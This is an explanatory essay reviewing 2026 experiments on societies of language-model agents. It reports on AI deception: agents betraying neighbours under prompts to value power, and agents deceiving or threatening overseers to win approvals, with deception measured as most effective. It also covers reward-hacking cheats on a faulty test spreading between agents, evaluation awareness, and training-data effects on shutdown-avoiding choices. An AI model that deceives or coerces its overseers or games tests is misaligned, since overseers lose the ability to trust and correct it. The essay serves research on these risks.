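The researchers used prompts to emphasise or remove one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. GPT-5 then counted seven kinds of behaviour in the records, including power-seeking, betrayal, deception and cooperation. Emphasising power had a correlation of 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. Removing it had a correlation of −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. In one case, a resident demanded resources from another and attacked after being refused. In a second case, a resident whose prompt removed benevolence sent a weaker neighbour reassuring messages before attacking.

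Emphasising power also correlated with more cooperation (0.67). The two can go together because agents can cooperate against others. For example, one resident invited another to "join forces with me for a guaranteed attack".

The community collapsed quickly when every resident lacked benevolence, and its prospects worsened sharply even when only about a quarter did. Emphasising power kept the population down, with a sharp change once about three quarters of residents had that value. But removing power also shrank the gap between the community's stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse, from 19.0 residents to 11.2. Removing benevolence shrank the gap to 5.4.

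These results support Thorstad's view that what agents value matters as well as what would be useful to them, since the same shortage led to very different amounts of betrayal. They are weaker evidence about AI systems with different goals, because no run included two groups with opposing values. In the main runs, all the residents were assigned the same value, and in the others, some were assigned it and the rest were assigned none. Telling a model to value power and then counting its attempts to seize it also partly tests whether the model follows instructions. Zhang and colleagues add that GPT-5, which judged the agents, may share their biases.

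### Influence without resources

In contest models, an agent's influence depends on what it can spend. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had little to spend and had to change another agent's mind. Most of the target agents had authority over the agent trying to influence them and had written rules to apply, unlike the simulated shoppers and voters in *Moloch's Bargain*.

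In three of the five environments, one agent asked an overseer to approve something the rules gave grounds to reject: a plan that conflicted with a data protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered research plan. In the other two, the agents were equals who either negotiated a meeting time for their users or worked on related research while sharing a forum. The researchers told the influencing agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the other agent's work or put a named person at risk.

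| Method | Rise in approvals by overseers | Influencer got its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuasion | 19 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coercion | 6 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without these instructions, the influencer got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7% of negotiations. All three methods helped it win, but persuasion and coercion also caused many negotiations to fail, usually because the influencer turned down a compromise. Negotiations with coercion had a shorter maximum length, which may have made failure more common. On average, the failed negotiations offset most of the influencer's gains. Bargaining models that assume the parties will find a deal whenever one exists don't account for such failures.

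In the research environment, which tested only persuasion, the other agent changed direction 21 percentage points more often. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points.

Threats affected overseers less than the influencers' willingness to make them would suggest. Overseers that rejected a request after a threat identified the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they wrote that the threat had no bearing on their decision. Overseers that approved the request never gave the threat as a reason. When told to make threats, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 did so in nearly every run, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221.

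Making a verbal threat doesn't commit a model to carrying it out, and models sometimes make threats they can't carry out. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game in which two models can message each other, 28% of the messages that losing models sent near the end were bluffs of this kind. In Christiano's example of a destructive minority, by contrast, the threat works because the majority believes it.

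The results bear on whether a majority can copy a minority's methods. Every model that Smith and colleagues tested could sway overseers, but deception worked best, and an AI that won't lie can't copy it. When the analysis included only runs in which the influencer used the method as instructed, which excludes persuasion that relied on false claims, deception raised approvals by about 36 points and persuasion by about 18. That difference would be a form of alignment tax for an honest AI competing over what an overseer believes.

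The measured effects on overseers may be overestimates. An influencing agent could keep arguing after a rejection, but the comparison runs ended with the overseer's first decision, so part of the measured effect may come from having more chances. Many of the agents told to persuade also lied, despite instructions not to. In the oversight environments, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim.

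### Conduct that spreads by example

In most of the models, each player's strategy depends on its own goals. Agents that read each other's work may instead adopt a strategy because another agent used it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

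In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code for the cheat instead of pasting in their teammate's, which is close to what Christiano means by stealing a strategy.

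Agents copied cheats less often when they were told the cheats had been rejected, but many still did. Even a rejected cheat can show an agent how to pass the test. When a note added that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

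The spread of cheating had limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. When a new agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, little more than the usual 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiments are evidence that a group's conduct isn't just the sum of what its members do alone. But the agents weren't competing, so the experiments don't show that a method of gaining influence would spread between rivals, who have reason to hide what works. If most of the AI systems that serve people ran on a few models and read each other's work, one successful shortcut could change the behavior of many of them without any change in their training. Fewer members of Taylor's majority might then do what people wanted,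 even though the majority would be the same size.

### How far simulated contests can be trusted

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of AI agents would need four things: members that pursue their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to act independently, and a large population with lasting interactions. It concludes that existing systems have only some of these. The experiments above have similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues' agents had separate tasks and could bargain freely, but they numbered only five. Vaid's networks were much larger, but all the agents in them worked on the same problem.

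In most of these studies, researchers gave the agents their goals in a prompt. Smith and colleagues told agents to deceive, so their results show how well a model can deceive when asked, not how often it would do so unasked. A prompted goal may also be less stable than one acquired in training. An agent that betrays its neighbour because it was prompted to value power might stop as soon as the prompt changed.

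The stakes are simulated too, and models sometimes notice. One of Kumar and colleagues' agents reasoned, "This is a negotiation exercise", then considered what the graders were probably checking. Smith and colleagues did not control for this awareness and note that it could affect behavior in either direction. A model might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

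Many of the contests also pit copies of one model against each other. Copies tend to have the same habits and make the same mistakes, so a group of them may agree unusually easily or all rush for the same resource. Results from one pairing may not carry over to another. In Smith and colleagues' meeting negotiations, for example, persuasion often worked against two of the models but mostly backfired against the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer refused.

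Finally, a model may imitate stories in its training data. Those data contain many accounts of AI systems that lie and seize power, and a model competing for resources might do the same without first reasoning that this would serve its goal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the material about AI, then asked them to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The harmful action always offered something useful to an AI with almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

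| Material about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, scenarios related to the added text | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added text made up only about 1% of the training data. Examples of good behaviour had a larger effect than examples of bad behaviour, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to unrelated scenarios. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with good examples still made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. When a prompt told both to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model with bad examples behaved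 better than the ordinary one after this further training.

Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, not contests, and their models were much smaller than the leading ones. But the scenarios offered every model the same advantages, and the rate of harmful choices still ranged from 9% to 51% depending on the model's training data. When agents in a simulated contest grab resources, the game's incentives may therefore be only part of the cause. Repeating the contests with models trained on different accounts of AI would help to separate the effects of incentives from those of training data.
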